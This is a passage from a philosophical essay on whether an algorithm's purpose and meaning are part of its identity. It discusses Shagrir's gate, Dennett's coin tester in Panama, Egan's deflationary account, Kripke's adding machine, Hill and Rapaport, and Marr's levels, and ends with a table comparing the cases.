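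This shows that each description can be true or false in its own context. But the context still has to supply one of the two labellings, and Shagrir and Piccinini disagree about what makes that labelling correct.

The choice also affects what counts as a fault. Suppose the three-voltage gate ages and one day outputs middle when both inputs are high. Both descriptions read the inputs as 1 and 1, but the output is 0 under the AND description, which is a mistake, and 1 under the OR description, which is correct. Coelho Mollo, in *Against computational perspectivalism*, says that a theory of physical computation should allow for the difference between correct computing and miscomputing. If the description depended only on an observer's point of view, whether the gate was faulty would depend on it too. A repairer who knew what the gate was for would have a better reason than that to replace it.

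The argument continued in January 2026, in an online symposium on a book by the philosopher Frances Egan. Egan (2026) writes in her summary, *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, that a computational description is justified if it captures the causal organisation behind an ability, and that we attribute content for practical reasons. Shagrir replied in *On Egan’s Conception of Computation* that she had yet to say what she thinks about cases of indeterminacy. His gate is a hard case for her first claim, because "AND" and "OR" each capture its causal organisation once we group the voltages.

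## The same mechanism in new surroundings

Shagrir's gate could be an AND gate or an OR gate without being moved. In his 1987 paper "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality", the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagines taking the coin tester from a drinks machine, a mechanism whose job seems clear, and moving it to another country.

### A coin machine in Panama

Dennett's coin tester was built in an American factory to detect US quarters. He calls it a two-bitser, after "two bits", American slang for a quarter. When a customer inserts a quarter, the device enters a state Dennett labels Q and accepts the coin. Some metal slugs also put it into state Q. People call that a mistake, but nothing physical makes it one, because a good slug causes Q in the same way as a quarter does. Dennett says that only the shared intentions of the designers, builders, owners and users make the device a quarter detector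 rather than a quarter-or-slug detector.

Then someone ships the device to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters. The coins carry different designs, but they match in weight, thickness, diameter and metal, and a standard vending machine can't tell them apart. In the United States, the device makes a mistake if it accepts a quarter-balboa. In Panama, on Dennett's telling, it makes a mistake if it accepts a US quarter. (In real life US coins are legal tender in Panama and the two coins have the same value, so most owners would welcome both. The example needs an owner who wants only quarter-balboas.)

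Dennett decides when the change takes place by following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who explains a thing's function by what it was selected for. If the holder of the Pepsi franchise in Panama picked this device because it can detect quarter-balboas, its first acceptance of one is correct, even if a counter inside still shows ten years of American coins. If the device arrived by mistake or by coincidence, its first acceptance means nothing. But once people with the authority to put it to work notice that it is useful, its later acceptances count as correct. So the change requires no event inside the device and can happen before it receives any Panamanian coins.

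Fodor told Dennett that the vending machine was irrelevant to the study of minds. In his view, an artifact's states are about things only because of how people use it, whereas human thoughts are about things in their own right. Dennett applies the same rules to artifacts and minds. He imagines that someone takes a man called Jones to a planet where animals called schmorses look just like horses. Dennett denies that there must be a fact about whether Jones, on seeing one, mistakenly believes he sees a horse or correctly believes he sees a schmorse. That claim is controversial, but the vending machine example doesn't depend on it, because Fodor and Dennett agree that people's purposes settle what the machine's states mean, though they leave open which people and which purposes.

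### The first week

Suppose the device starts operating in Panama on a Monday, and a customer buys a drink with a quarter-balboa that day. On Friday, a tourist buys a drink with a US quarter.

If the designer's intention gives a mechanism its goal, Monday's sale was a mistake and Friday's was correct, because the American engineers built the device for US quarters. On this account, the device has a goal as soon as it leaves the factory, which explains how it can fail at its job from the first day. But the account also implies that after twenty years of good service in Panama, every quarter-balboa the device had accepted would still be an error. One could reply that choosing a device for a job is a small act of design, so the new owner is a designer too, and the present owner's intention would be the one that counts.

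If present use determines the device's goal, the verdicts are reversed, provided that the owner has put the device to work on quarter-balboas. The case is harder if the machine came by mistake and only the customers have noticed, and they are already using it to turn quarter-balboas into drinks. If their use gave the device its goal, so would the use of a boy with a pocketful of slugs, and accepting his slugs would be a success. Anyone who bases the goal on use therefore has to say whose use counts, which is why Dennett mentions authority, and how much use is enough. Dennett imagines someone using the device as a doorstop, and asks how long it would have to serve as one before it stopped being a two-bitser.

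If a history of selection determines the machine's function, whether a sale was correct depends on who or what did the selecting. If the owner's choice is enough, Monday's sale was correct in a machine that the owner picked, but neither correct nor mistaken in one that arrived by mistake. If the manager noticed the machine on Thursday and kept it for quarter-balboas, Friday's sale was a mistake. But selection can also mean copying. The factory kept making this model because earlier ones accepted US quarters and sold well. By that history, accepting Monday's coin was an error, and a week in Panama can't change the machine's function. For that, the factory would have to make more of these machines because they accept quarter-balboas.

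The slower kind of selection seems unsuited to explaining what a vending machine is for, because its owner can decide that. It is more useful for explaining what hearts and eyes are for, since nobody designed or chose them. On this account, a heart is for pumping blood because ancestors whose hearts pumped blood survived and had offspring with similar hearts.

However, selection can leave the goal unclear. Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* discusses the state that makes a frog shoot out its tongue. Supporters of the selection account have variously said that this state indicates a fly, frog food, or a small dark moving thing. All three descriptions fit the frog's history, because the things its ancestors caught and ate were all three. If the frog strikes at a rolling lead pellet, it has made a mistake under the first two descriptions but not the third. The coin machine's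 owner could likewise have picked it for accepting quarter-balboas or for accepting discs of a certain size and metal, but we can ask the owner which it was.

### A visual module that could hear

None of these accounts implies that the coin tester works differently in Panama, so someone could still say it does the same computation there. *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (Egan, 1999) defends a view of this kind for the mechanisms of the mind.

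Egan adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Davies. One part of the visual system, the "visex", works out how far away things are from the small differences between the images in the two eyes. In another creature, a physically identical part, the "audex", belongs to the auditory system and works out a property of sounds. If a surgeon swapped the two, nothing would change in either creature's behaviour or in the rest of its head. Egan concludes that they are the same computational mechanism, because they compute the same mathematical function. On this view, the rest of the organism is "just so much environment". Davies had used the example to support the opposite conclusion.

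Suppose, as a gross simplification, that the module divides 340 by whatever number it receives, so that given 170 it returns 2. In the visual system, 170 is the difference between the two images, in suitable units, and 2 is a distance in metres. In the auditory system, the same division converts a frequency of 170 cycles per second into a wavelength of 2 metres, because sound travels at about 340 metres per second.

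Egan also considers an environment in which light travels along bent paths. The visex would return the same numbers there, but they would no longer be distances. Like the cook on Rapaport's Moon, it would carry out its procedure without achieving the goal.

When a vision scientist says that the module represents depth, Egan regards this as a gloss, an informal description that connects the mathematics with the ability the scientist wants to explain. The gloss can't be arbitrary, because the module's states must vary with real distances in the creature's normal surroundings. The states might also happen to match the moves in a chess game, but that match would be of no interest, because the scientist wants to explain sight and the states have no causal connection to the chessboard.

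Her main argument for identifying mechanisms this way is that it makes theories more general, since one description covers the module wherever it is. An apparently strange consequence is that the states described by a computational theory of vision are not essentially visual. Two of her critics, Keith Butler and Lawrence Shapiro, treated this as close to a refutation. Egan accepts it, since a theory of sight needn't be built from parts that are visual in themselves. In 2001, *Content computation and externalism* reported that the majority view was that content doesn't identify computations, with Davies among the dissenters.

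### Peacocke's reply

Christopher Peacocke had argued in 1994 that views like Egan's leave psychologists unable to explain what they want to explain, such as why someone sees a cup as two metres away. Seeing the cup that way is a state with content, and Peacocke said that a computational explanation that mentions only formal properties explains only those properties, not the content.

Egan answers that we can use content to describe what we want to explain without using it in the explanation. For the simple module, the explanation would be that it divides 340 by its input, and that in normal surroundings the input halves when the distance doubles. The output therefore doubles too. When we call the output a representation of depth, we add that this process is how the creature sees depth.

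Peacocke (1999), in *Computation as Involving Content*, replied that only explanations involving content can answer certain "how" questions, support claims about what content a state would have had in other circumstances, and reach the kind of generality that psychology needs. He added that purely formal descriptions don't determine content, and that all these points apply even to Turing machines.

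In the example, the "how" question is how a woman knows that a cup is two metres away. "Something in her head divided 340 by 170" doesn't answer it until we add what the numbers stand for. The second point concerns claims such as "if the cup had been four metres away, she would have seen it as four metres away." Egan can explain most of this formally, since at four metres the input would have been 85 and the module would have returned 4. Both Peacocke and Egan accept that the formal description alone doesn't supply the step from "4" to "four metres", but Peacocke counts that step as part of the computational explanation and Egan counts it as part of the gloss.

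Generality favours neither side as clearly as each suggests. An engineer repairing the visex would want Egan's classification, which groups it with the audex. A psychologist comparing how animals judge distance would want a classification by content, which would group the visex with a module in another animal that also finds depth from two images but uses a different formula.

Peacocke's and Egan's views on Turing machines are closer than they look. Peacocke's machine copies strokes, which doubles a number only in a suitable notation. Egan identifies a mechanism by the mathematical function it computes, not by the strings it manipulates, and she admitted in 1999 that this is already a semantic description of a sort. She excludes from that description only content about the world, such as depth or pitch.

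### Egan's 2025 book

Egan restated her view in *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025). In her online summary of the book, she still holds that a mental state of the same kind could have had a different content, or none. She calls the numbers that a mechanism's states stand for its "mathematical content", and keeps them in the theory itself. But she plays down even this content, saying there is little point in asking whether the states of a mechanism that subtracts vectors really represent particular vectors. Orlandi (2026) explains in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* that Egan compares such numbers with a scale of measurement. We can say that an object has a mass of seven grams without supposing that it has any meaningful relation to the number seven.

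According to the summary, Egan also holds that a state is accurate or mistaken only relative to a gloss that someone has adopted for a purpose. She returns to the frog, saying that a theorist may choose "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing" depending on what needs explaining. Applied to the coin machine, her view leads to much the same conclusion as Dennett's. The machine's physical response to a coin is a fact about the machine, but calling that response a mistake depends on a description that suits people's interests.

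Orlandi objects that Egan assumes what she needs to prove. The auditory and visual systems may well compute the same function, but the question is whether their states are of the same kind. Orlandi thinks it matters what the states are designed to represent, and notes that one type of barometer can serve as an altimeter or as a tyre gauge. The objection is fair, because the swap example shows that we can classify mechanisms without mentioning content, not that we must. But the barometer doesn't settle the question either, since Egan could call it one instrument with several uses and Orlandi could call it a different gauge in each.

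Shagrir had challenged Egan to say what determines whether his gate computes AND or OR. In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan says that ordinary causal facts do, since the gate responds differently to the different voltages it receives in the two cases. She thinks that once someone has specified that behaviour, content isn't needed to settle anything further. Her answer resembles Dewhurst's appeal to the full table of voltages. But Shagrir points out that if a theory doesn't distinguish the AND explanation from the OR explanation, mathematical content becomes a gloss as well. Egan would then need some other way to say which function identifies the mechanism.

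### Kripke's doubt about machines

Saul Kripke had raised a more basic difficulty in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Even if everyone agrees on what a machine's symbols stand for, its physical behaviour may not settle which function it is supposed to compute.

An adding machine with gears accepts two whole numbers, each from 0 to 99. If it gives the right sum for all 10,000 possible pairs, its results fit addition. They also fit a function that gives the sum when both numbers are below 100 and 5 otherwise. (Kripke used a similar function, with 57 as the limit, to ask what a person means by "plus".) The two functions differ only for numbers the machine can't accept, so no test of it could provide evidence for one over the other.

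Real machines also break. Suppose one gear has a short tooth, so that the machine shows 11 for 7 + 5 but is right about everything else. Its owner takes it back to the shop. But a teacher might have ordered a physically identical machine, with the tooth made short on purpose, to give pupils one wrong answer to find. In the teacher's machine 11 is the correct output, and a mechanic who fitted a perfect gear would introduce a fault. Kripke concludes that whether a machine malfunctions depends on the program its designer intended, not on the machine considered only as a physical object.

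We must know what the machine is for before we can say which conditions are ideal for it, so we can't determine what it computes by imagining it with perfect parts and unlimited room for digits. The owner and the teacher disagree about which gear is perfect, and someone could extend the machine to larger numbers in more than one way.

Jeff Buechner has developed the argument in two papers. "Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules" (2011) concerns Kripke's use of it against functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by their causal roles, much as a machine's states are defined by its program. A functionalist has to say which program a brain is running, but that depends on which events in the brain count as breakdowns, and there is no designer to consult. In "Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?" (2018), Buechner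 extends the problem to ordinary computers. The standard view is that a computer is a physical machine that performs computations. If its physical nature doesn't settle which computations those are, he argues, we lack a good understanding of what computers are. The designer's intentions may settle that a machine is an adder, but then being an adder isn't a physical property of the machine alone.

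This is also a problem for Egan, since her mathematical function is supposed to identify a mechanism in any surroundings. She could say that the machine with the short tooth computes an unusual function, the one with 11 in it. But then it can never compute its function wrongly, and we need something further to call the 11 a fault. Her account of error suggests that this would be a purpose someone brings to the machine.

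In "Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox" (1990), Millikan offered a reply that doesn't rely on a designer. A male hoverfly chases a passing female by turning through an angle that depends on how fast her image crosses his eye. His ancestors met only a limited number of females, so many strange rules fit everything they did. But Millikan asks which rule explains why the ancestors who followed it caught females and left offspring. A strange rule may add a clause for cases that never arose, and that clause never helped a hoverfly. So the fly's mechanism is supposed to follow the ordinary rule, and a fly that turns the wrong way has made an error even if its body is built to turn that way.

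The reply works well for the short tooth on a mass-produced adder. The factory kept copying the design because it gave customers correct sums, and showing 11 for 7 + 5 did not help sell it. The reply is weaker against "5 in every other case". Past sales are the same whichever function we name, so Millikan has to insist that the simpler function gives the better explanation. Kripke could answer that simplicity helps us choose between two hypotheses only if there is already a fact that makes one of them correct. And the teacher's machine is the only one of its kind, so it has no history of copying. Millikan traces the purposes of such new devices to those of their makers, so we would still have to ask the teacher, or whoever took the order, whether 11 was a mistake.

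## Whether a purpose is part of the algorithm

One way to settle whether the teacher's adding machine is faulty is to include its purpose in the algorithm, as the wide view does. Robin Hill and Raymond Turner both give reasons for doing so. Rapaport thinks the steps are enough without the purpose.

### Hill's two definitions

Hill starts from methods that programmers know by name, such as Binary Search, rather than Turing machines. She first defines an algorithm as a "finite, abstract, effective, compound control structure, imperatively given". This means a finite set of several steps, expressed as instructions rather than statements of fact, that requires no judgment and belongs to no particular time or place. Her second definition adds that an algorithm accomplishes a given purpose "under given provisions".

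The provisions in Hill's definition of an algorithm are preconditions. Binary search finds a name in a phone book by opening it in the middle, discarding the half that can't contain the name, and repeating this on the other half. If the entries are out of order, someone can follow every step and still miss a name that is there. Hill therefore counts the ordering as part of the algorithm.

She uses examples to argue for including the purpose. Rot13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, starting again at A after Z, so HELLO becomes URYYB. The steps don't include the purpose, which is to hide a text from a casual reader, or the fact that repeating them decodes the text, because 13 is half of 26. Another example is Eliza, a program from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist by turning phrases from the user's sentences into questions. People admire Eliza because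 such a simple method could imitate a conversation, and they couldn't admire that without knowing what the program was for.

These examples show that people need a purpose to learn or appreciate an algorithm, but not that the purpose is part of the algorithm. Someone who knew nothing about hiding text could still prove from the steps of Rot13 that applying it twice restores the original.

Ordinary usage gives Hill some support. Black's entry *algorithm*, in a dictionary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines the word as "a computable set of steps to achieve a desired result". In a later blog post, Hill quotes Immanuel Kant on imperatives that direct how some end may be attained, and asks what else an algorithm could be. But an order such as "Shut the door" can be complete without including the reason for it.

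Hill also keeps her first definition for cases where including a purpose causes problems. She says that one algorithm can accomplish more than one task. For example, sorting index cards by a number that several cards share also groups those cards, and grouping may be what the user wanted. If algorithms were counted by their purposes, sorting and grouping would require two different algorithms.

### Telling a crash from a success

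Another argument for purposes is that we need them to judge whether a program ran correctly. In *What is Software?*, Suber (1988) considers what happens when someone packages a random string of bits as a program and runs it. The computer will probably crash, but Suber sees no reason to deny that it executed the bits, since they affected the machine, perhaps by freezing the keyboard. Some programmers even rely on a crash to close a badly written program that has no other exit. To distinguish that crash from one that destroys an afternoon's work, we have to mention what the programmer wanted. Any other dividing line would be arbitrary, such as calling every run of less than five seconds a crash.

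Suber only partly supports the wide view, though. He argues that software is simply pattern, and that any definite pattern could be software for some possible machine. He doesn't treat purpose as essential to a program, because that would exclude by definition any program that nobody wrote, perhaps including patterns in the brain. He claims only that we need a purpose to judge a run.

Turner goes further in his book *Computational Artifacts* (2018), where he asks whether anyone could say what a program is without mentioning its intended function. Rapaport takes his answer to be no. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turner classes programs with technical artifacts such as screwdrivers, which have both a structure (a metal blade and a handle) and a function (turning screws). A splinter of rock that happened to fit a screw would have a suitable structure, but it wouldn't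 be a screwdriver, because nobody made it to turn screws. A program's text is its structure, and its specification states its function.

### Programs without a point

Rapaport agrees that people write commercial programs for a purpose, but he denies that a program needs one. A program meant to compute one function may compute another by mistake and still express a good algorithm. Someone could also write a program that does arithmetic for no reason, such as multiplying a number by 7, subtracting 3 and doubling the result, so that 2 gives 22. This program is exact and halts even though it has no purpose.

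Hill would exclude some programs of this kind, such as one that reads a value, manipulates it and then writes out the original value. But she allows that even a trivial task could be someone's goal. If so, the arithmetic program could become an algorithm when a teacher set it as an exercise, even though no line of it had changed. Rapaport compares unused algorithms with non-Euclidean geometry, which found an application only later. On his account, the algorithm existed all along and then acquired a use, which seems the more natural description.

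A defender of the wide view could avoid this result by saying that every procedure has at least the purpose of producing whatever it produces. But then a purpose would add nothing to the steps. Hill rules this out by requiring the purpose to be known in advance, not worked out afterwards from what the procedure does.

Rapaport also quotes Dennett's remark in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that evolution can be an algorithm, and can have produced us, without being "an algorithm for producing us". The remark distinguishes what a process produces from its purpose, but it is a weaker counterexample to Hill than the arithmetic program. Hill doesn't count the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die by fixed rules, as an algorithm, because the rules specify no goal and no stopping point. She could say the same about evolution. Clause 2 of Rapaport's own definition also requires an algorithm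 to halt, so by that definition evolution looks like a procedure and not an algorithm.

### Adding without knowing it

Rapaport's other reply comes from his own experience. In 1992 he was about to teach a class how to use a spreadsheet, though he had never used one himself. His teaching assistant told him to type a number in each of two cells, then type an equals sign in a third cell and click on the first two. His version of the program didn't need a plus sign, and he followed the steps without knowing that he was adding. When she told him, he asked why she hadn't said so before they began.

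Rapaport concludes that a goal helps people understand what they are doing, but that they can achieve the goal by following the instructions blindly. He cites Dennett's observation that computers were once people who had to understand arithmetic, and that Turing saw how to do their work without that understanding.

The story shows that an executor need not know the goal, but this is no objection to the wide view, because clause 3 of Rapaport's definition requires only that the goal come about. The assistant's instructions were for adding even while Rapaport didn't know it, much as a courier can deliver a summons without knowing what is in the envelope. Rapaport's complaint also supports Hill's observation that learners want to know the task.

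Rapaport also concedes to Hill that, although a machine can add without understanding addition, people who want to use it for adding have to interpret its inputs and outputs as numbers. To do that, they need something like a user manual that explains what the procedure accomplishes.

### "Follow the rule book"

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle published a thought experiment now known as the Chinese Room. He imagines himself in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, which he can't read. He uses the book to work out which characters to send back, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle argues that he still understands no Chinese, and that a computer wouldn't understand it merely by following the same rules.

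Rapaport asks whether the man in the room was told "Follow the rule book!" or "To understand Chinese, follow the rule book!" The rules and the replies are the same either way. If he heard only the shorter order, he can truthfully say that he doesn't know what he is doing, except that he is following a book. In Rapaport's view, the Chinese speaker outside can also truthfully tell the man that he is understanding Chinese, just as a character in Molière learns that he has been speaking prose for forty years.

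The comparison assumes that people can understand a language without being aware of it, as they can speak prose without knowing the word "prose". Searle denies that assumption. He could say that the longer order names a goal that the procedure never reaches.

Naming the goal also helps the man in the room less than it helped Rapaport. Rapaport already knew what addition was, so once his assistant had named it, he could predict that 2 and 3 would give 5. The man still can't tell, even after hearing the longer order, whether the last question was about the weather or his health.

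In the earlier cases, once people knew the goal, they could agree on whether it had been met. In the Chinese Room, they agree about every step and every reply but still disagree about whether the man has achieved the goal. If the instruction had been "to answer questions in Chinese, follow the rule book", both Rapaport and Searle could say he had succeeded.

### Gaps in the instructions

Rapaport admits that he once needed to know the goal himself. His wife had opened a restaurant, and she gave him detailed written instructions for the morning's paperwork and banking. He says the instructions had gaps that he couldn't fill without knowing why he was doing each task. This bothered him because he believes an algorithm should say only "do A". He decided that his wife had given him "a sketch" of an algorithm, and that a complete one would have made the reasons unnecessary.

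Suppose the instructions were to copy yesterday's takings onto the deposit slip, but the till showed two totals, one including card payments and one for cash alone. Someone who knew that the slip was for the cash in the bag would copy the cash total. If the instructions were instead to "copy the cash total", anyone could follow them without asking why.

But a goal can matter even when the instructions leave nothing open. The blocks robot had an instruction for every moment, and it kept building after it dropped the block. A person who knew the aim was a tower would have stopped. Rapaport could call this a gap too, since the program had no instruction for dropped blocks. In that case, any procedure that acts on the world will probably have gaps, because nobody can list everything that might go wrong. His claim is convincing for long division on paper but less so for a trip to the bank. He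 himself says that a robot able to do the whole job, including talking to a teller, would almost certainly count as intelligent.

People also need to know the goal to choose a procedure. One of Hill's examples, Bitmap Sort, uses a row of switches, one for each possible number. It turns on the switch for every number in the pile of cards, then reads off the numbers whose switches are on, in order. If two cards have the same number, that number appears only once in the result. This suits someone who wants to know which postcodes have customers, but not someone who wants every customer's postcode in order. Whoever picks the method has to know which list is wanted, but the machine can run it without that information.

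### Whether the narrow view can explain error

Someone who holds the narrow view can easily explain a breakdown. If the instructions call for a 1 and the machine prints a 0, the machine has departed from the procedure, whatever the procedure is for.

Whether a mismatch between a program and a definition counts as a bug depends on how the definition is used. In *Computational Intention*, Turner (2020) discusses the definition of the greatest common divisor, which on its own is only mathematics. It becomes a specification when someone gives it authority over a program, so that if the two disagree, the programmer changes the program. But suppose someone finds the program on a scrap of paper, tries it on a few numbers, and guesses that it finds greatest common divisors. The definition is now a theory about the program, and the finder changes it if the program behaves differently.

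Suppose the program prints the wrong one of its two stored numbers, so that it gives 8 for 20 and 12 instead of 4. A customer who ordered a program to compute greatest common divisors would call this a bug, while someone who found the program without knowing its purpose would conclude that it computes something else. Both see the same text and output, so nobody can tell from the procedure alone whether it has a bug.

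The narrow view can still explain the bug as a mismatch between the procedure and a separate specification. It also lets different people apply different standards. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, developers fairly often mark users' bug reports as "invalid" or "won't fix", sometimes because the program is doing what the developers intended.

Turner describes a similar choice when an abstract machine and a physical one don't match. If the abstract machine is a specification, the device needs repair, but if it only describes the device, the description is wrong. So even the narrow explanation of a breakdown assumes that someone intends this machine to carry out this procedure. This intention is much less than a goal, because it doesn't include a reason for wanting the procedure carried out.

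The wide view has its own difficulty with error. If success is part of what makes something an algorithm, as clause 3 requires, no sorting algorithm can be faulty. Hill accepts this, and holds that an algorithm for a task performs it and that any failure lies in the implementation or the application. But if a textbook printed a sorting method that went wrong on some lists, most programmers would say the algorithm itself was wrong. A milder wide view could keep the opening "to accomplish G" and drop clause 3. The textbook's method would then be a bad algorithm for sorting. This view explains the error as well as the narrow view does, and the two differ only over whether the goal is part of the algorithm or a separate standard for judging it.

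### Marr's levels

In *Vision* (1982), the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. As Rapaport presents them, the computational level describes what the system does, the algorithmic level how it does it, and the physical level how the algorithm is implemented in practice.

Marr's readers disagree about the computational level. Egan takes it to specify a mathematical function, and another reader, Anderson, takes it to specify a goal or purpose. Shagrir and the philosopher William Bechtel suggest that Marr ran together two questions, what the system computes and why. For adding up the restaurant's cash, the separate answers might be:

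- **Why:** to find out how much cash to take to the bank
- **What:** addition, which pairs 200 and 350 with 550
- **Algorithm:** add the digits in each column from the right, carrying where necessary
- **Implementation:** a spreadsheet on a laptop, or a person with a pencil

These answers can vary independently. The same addition could give the score in a card game, and different methods can produce the same sum, as with the Arabic and Roman adders. Rapaport writes "to G" before the algorithm and the implementation as well as the function. Someone who holds the narrow view could delete "to G" from the algorithm and the implementation without removing any of the steps.

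Under this division, Hill includes two kinds of purpose. Her purpose for Binary Search is to find a value in a sorted list. This is a "what", and one can prove that the steps achieve it. Her purpose for Rot13 is to hide a text from readers. This is a "why", and whether the steps achieve it depends on what readers can do. A defender of the narrow view could accept a proof of what the steps compute and still leave readers out of the algorithm.

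Both sides can be right to this extent. We can identify the column method without knowing about the bank, but we need to know about the bank to explain why anyone is using the method that morning.

Moving purposes to a separate level settles the dispute only if both sides agree on what the system computes, and they don't always. M13, the machine whose users write in base 13, could be computing a function on strings of digits or a function on numbers, and Shagrir's gate could be computing AND or OR.

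### The cases side by side

In each of these cases, something about the procedure or the device stays the same while something else varies.

| Case | What stays the same | What varies | Narrow view | Wide view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollandaise on the Moon | Recipe | Environment | Works, if the cook can finish | Fails |
| Misplaced block | Program | Environment (the block's position) | Works | Fails |
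| Silent bell | Program | Physical link (the wire) | Works | Fails |
| Radar at Thule | Program | Environment (the source of the echoes) | Works as written | Fails |
| Chess and the Six-Day War | Program and run | Subject matter | One algorithm | Two |
| Fifteen and noughts and crosses | Program and run | Use | One algorithm | Two, unless the goals are really one |
| X-ray imaging and Sudoku | Update formula | Subject matter and some steps | Two algorithms with a common scheme | Two |
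| Clue and the dead lamp | Program and run | Subject matter | One algorithm | Two |
| M10 and M13 | Code and hardware | Notation | Both run it correctly | Only M10 does |
| Doubling a row of strokes | Machine table | Notation | One computation | One for each matching |
| Three-voltage gate | Circuit | Grouping of states | One computation | AND or OR |
| Coin tester in Panama | Mechanism | Use | Same operation | Different coins count as mistakes |
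| Visex and audex | Module | Environment (the rest of the creature) | One computation | Two |
| Adder with a short tooth | Gears | Use (what the buyer wanted) | No verdict until someone says which procedure it should follow | Faulty for the owner, correct for the teacher |
| Rapaport's spreadsheet | Keystrokes | What the user knows | One procedure | One, since the assistant's goal is the same |
| Chinese Room | Rules and replies | Whether the order names a goal | The man follows the rules correctly | Depends on whether he understands |

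The sauce, the block, the bell and the radar are cases of failure. Nobody doubts what "A is on B" or "missile" stands for, but the world doesn't match the description. The fix is to nudge the block, mend the wire or rewrite the procedure. Chess and the war, the row of strokes and the gate raise questions about meaning. Nothing has gone wrong in them, and people disagree about which description applies.

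M13's failure depends on what its output means to its users. It gives them a wrong answer, but its answers would be right for people who write in base 10, without any repair to the machine. Similarly, a coin tester's mistake can become a success under a new owner. But reinterpreting the hollandaise recipe would not turn the mess it produces on the Moon into hollandaise.

The cases of failure give little reason to include a purpose in the algorithm, because a separate specification, with its preconditions, explains them just as well. The cases of meaning are harder for the narrow view, because M13 neither meets nor fails the specification "Print the greatest common divisor" until someone says which numbers its numerals stand for.

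But meaning and purpose are different. The users of M10 and M13 both want to find a greatest common divisor, and their machines go through the same steps, so adding "to find the greatest common divisor" to the program wouldn't distinguish the two machines. The added phrase would also have to mention the notation, as Shapiro's version does. The two householders who switch on their hall lights at nine have different purposes, although their switches don't stand for anything. The wide view therefore contains two claims, that a goal helps to identify an algorithm and that the meaning of its symbols does, and someone could accept either one and reject the other.
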